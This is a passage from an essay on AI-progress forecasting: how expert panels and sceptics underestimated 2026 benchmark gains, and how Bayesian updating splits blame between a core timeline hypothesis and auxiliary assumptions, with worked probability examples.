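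A critic writing on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centres, while the speedup that AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. METR's November estimate puts the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. The prediction that had looked worst in February looked too cautious by November, partly because the speedup is so hard to measure that estimates of it vary widely.

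### A panel whose forecasts were too low

Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the results from late 2025. The median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure shortly after the survey closed, although a reader pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so this meant solving five.

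The same thing nearly happened in the spring. The median expert forecast that AI would reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) collects many such misses, including his own. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have done so in 2026, though mathematicians have not formally validated the proof.

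Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes two explanations for these misses. One is that they are a single mistake, because all AI abilities tend to rise together and a forecaster who underestimates the general pace will miss on everything at once. Three independent events with a 5% chance each would all happen only once in 8,000 times, but if all three depend on the same pace, the chance may be close to 1 in 20. The other is that good forecasters' usual method, starting from the historical rate and adjusting it slightly, works badly for AI. Forecasters can keep this method if they favour the first explanation, but should distrust their long-range forecasts as well if they favour the second.

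The panel still expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be decades away. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The demanding definition required an AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all of the valuable non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it did. Together, these forecasts imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

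These forecasts were collected only once, so they can't show whether the experts revised their views after their misses. The panel did answer one question twice, nine months apart, rating AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both averages moved slightly in the direction that the benchmark results suggest. The forecasters may also have had reasons not to revise further. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

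### Sceptics who kept their view

Two weeks after writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's November report, Karthik Tadepalli argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were updating too quickly. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because they think it requires data from other fields that is slow to collect. Tadepalli says the report gives them no reason to change their minds about that step. He also thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration.

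He is right about the step itself. But a forecast of *when* AI will match top experts depends on both steps, so someone who thought the first was decades away now has one less reason to expect a late date.

The writer Ramez Naam instead blames the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that METR's tasks are too tidy, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. He says OpenAI's real-world task length at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. His defence is stronger than most because he has separate evidence against the auxiliary assumption that the benchmarks reflect real work. But METR found the acceleration at Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data.

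According to Todd, Gary Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", which suggests he thought such progress very unlikely. But we can't tell from the phrase how much more likely he thought it would be if short timelines were correct, so we can't work out how far he should have revised his belief in them.

### What a median leaves out

Even a complete record of someone's forecasts doesn't show which assumption she blamed. Suppose two sceptics both assign a probability of 0.8 to h, "no AI will match top experts at nearly all cognitive work before 2035". Let a be "AI is not yet close to automating AI research". Both sceptics think a has a probability of 0.8 if h is true and 0.4 if h is false, which makes it 0.72 overall. Now suppose METR reports that AI progress has doubled in speed.

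The first sceptic thinks the report bears only on the auxiliary assumption a. She gives the report a probability of 0.02 if a is true and 0.3 if a is false, whether or not the core hypothesis h is true. The second sceptic thinks the report bears only on h, and gives it a probability of 0.1 if h is true and 0.25 if h is false.

| | P(h) before | P(h) after | P(a) before | P(a) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
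| First sceptic | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Second sceptic | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

A survey about h alone would record the same revision for both. Yet the first sceptic has nearly given up on a, while the second has kept most of her trust in it, so they will react quite differently to the next report about automated research. The first sceptic also shows the limit of Tadepalli's argument. Her evidence bears only on automation, but her confidence in h still falls because she thought a late date and slow automation went together. She could have kept her confidence in h unchanged only if she had treated the two as independent.

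A group's median forecast can also misrepresent how much its members revise. On an open forecasting site such as Metaculus, people join and leave, so the median can move even if nobody changes their mind. It can also stay the same while half the group revises upward and half downward. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the first problem by comparing forecasts from the same 264 people.

### Stating the likelihoods beforehand

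To measure how a forecaster divided the blame, a researcher would need seven numbers from her before the result: the probability of the core hypothesis h, the probability of the auxiliary a if h is true and if h is false, and the likelihood of the result for each of the four combinations of h and a being true or false. After the result, she would report her new probabilities for h and a. Tetlock's comparison could then show separately whether she had revised her probability for each too little.

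No project described here has collected all seven for AI timelines, but some have collected part of the list. Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues brought together 22 experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the risk that AI poses to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's data page for the project explains the method with an invented participant, Eve. She gives a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe ("doom") and a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. Her estimate of doom would stay at 3% if such an attack happened, so learning whether one had happened would give her no evidence about doom.

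If Eve had said 6% instead, her answers would have fixed her likelihoods. The probability of the attack would be 0.06 × 0.15/0.03 = 0.3 if a catastrophe is coming and about 0.145 if not, so the attack would roughly double her odds. She would also have to lower her 3% to about 2.5% if 2030 came without an attack. Anyone could later check whether she did. But Eve states no probability for an auxiliary, so they could check only the total change in her main view.

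In a pilot closer to the timeline dispute, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how it would affect society, given various hypothetical test results. A participant who considered a result like the one METR later reported from Anthropic could now compare her current view with the one she said she would hold.

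Few people will answer long lists of conditional questions, but AI forecasters might, at low cost. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. The institute's researchers also said that an AI told to adopt the short-timeline view just raises its estimates on every AI question, without working out what that view implies about each one. Its answers therefore can't serve as likelihoods on h.
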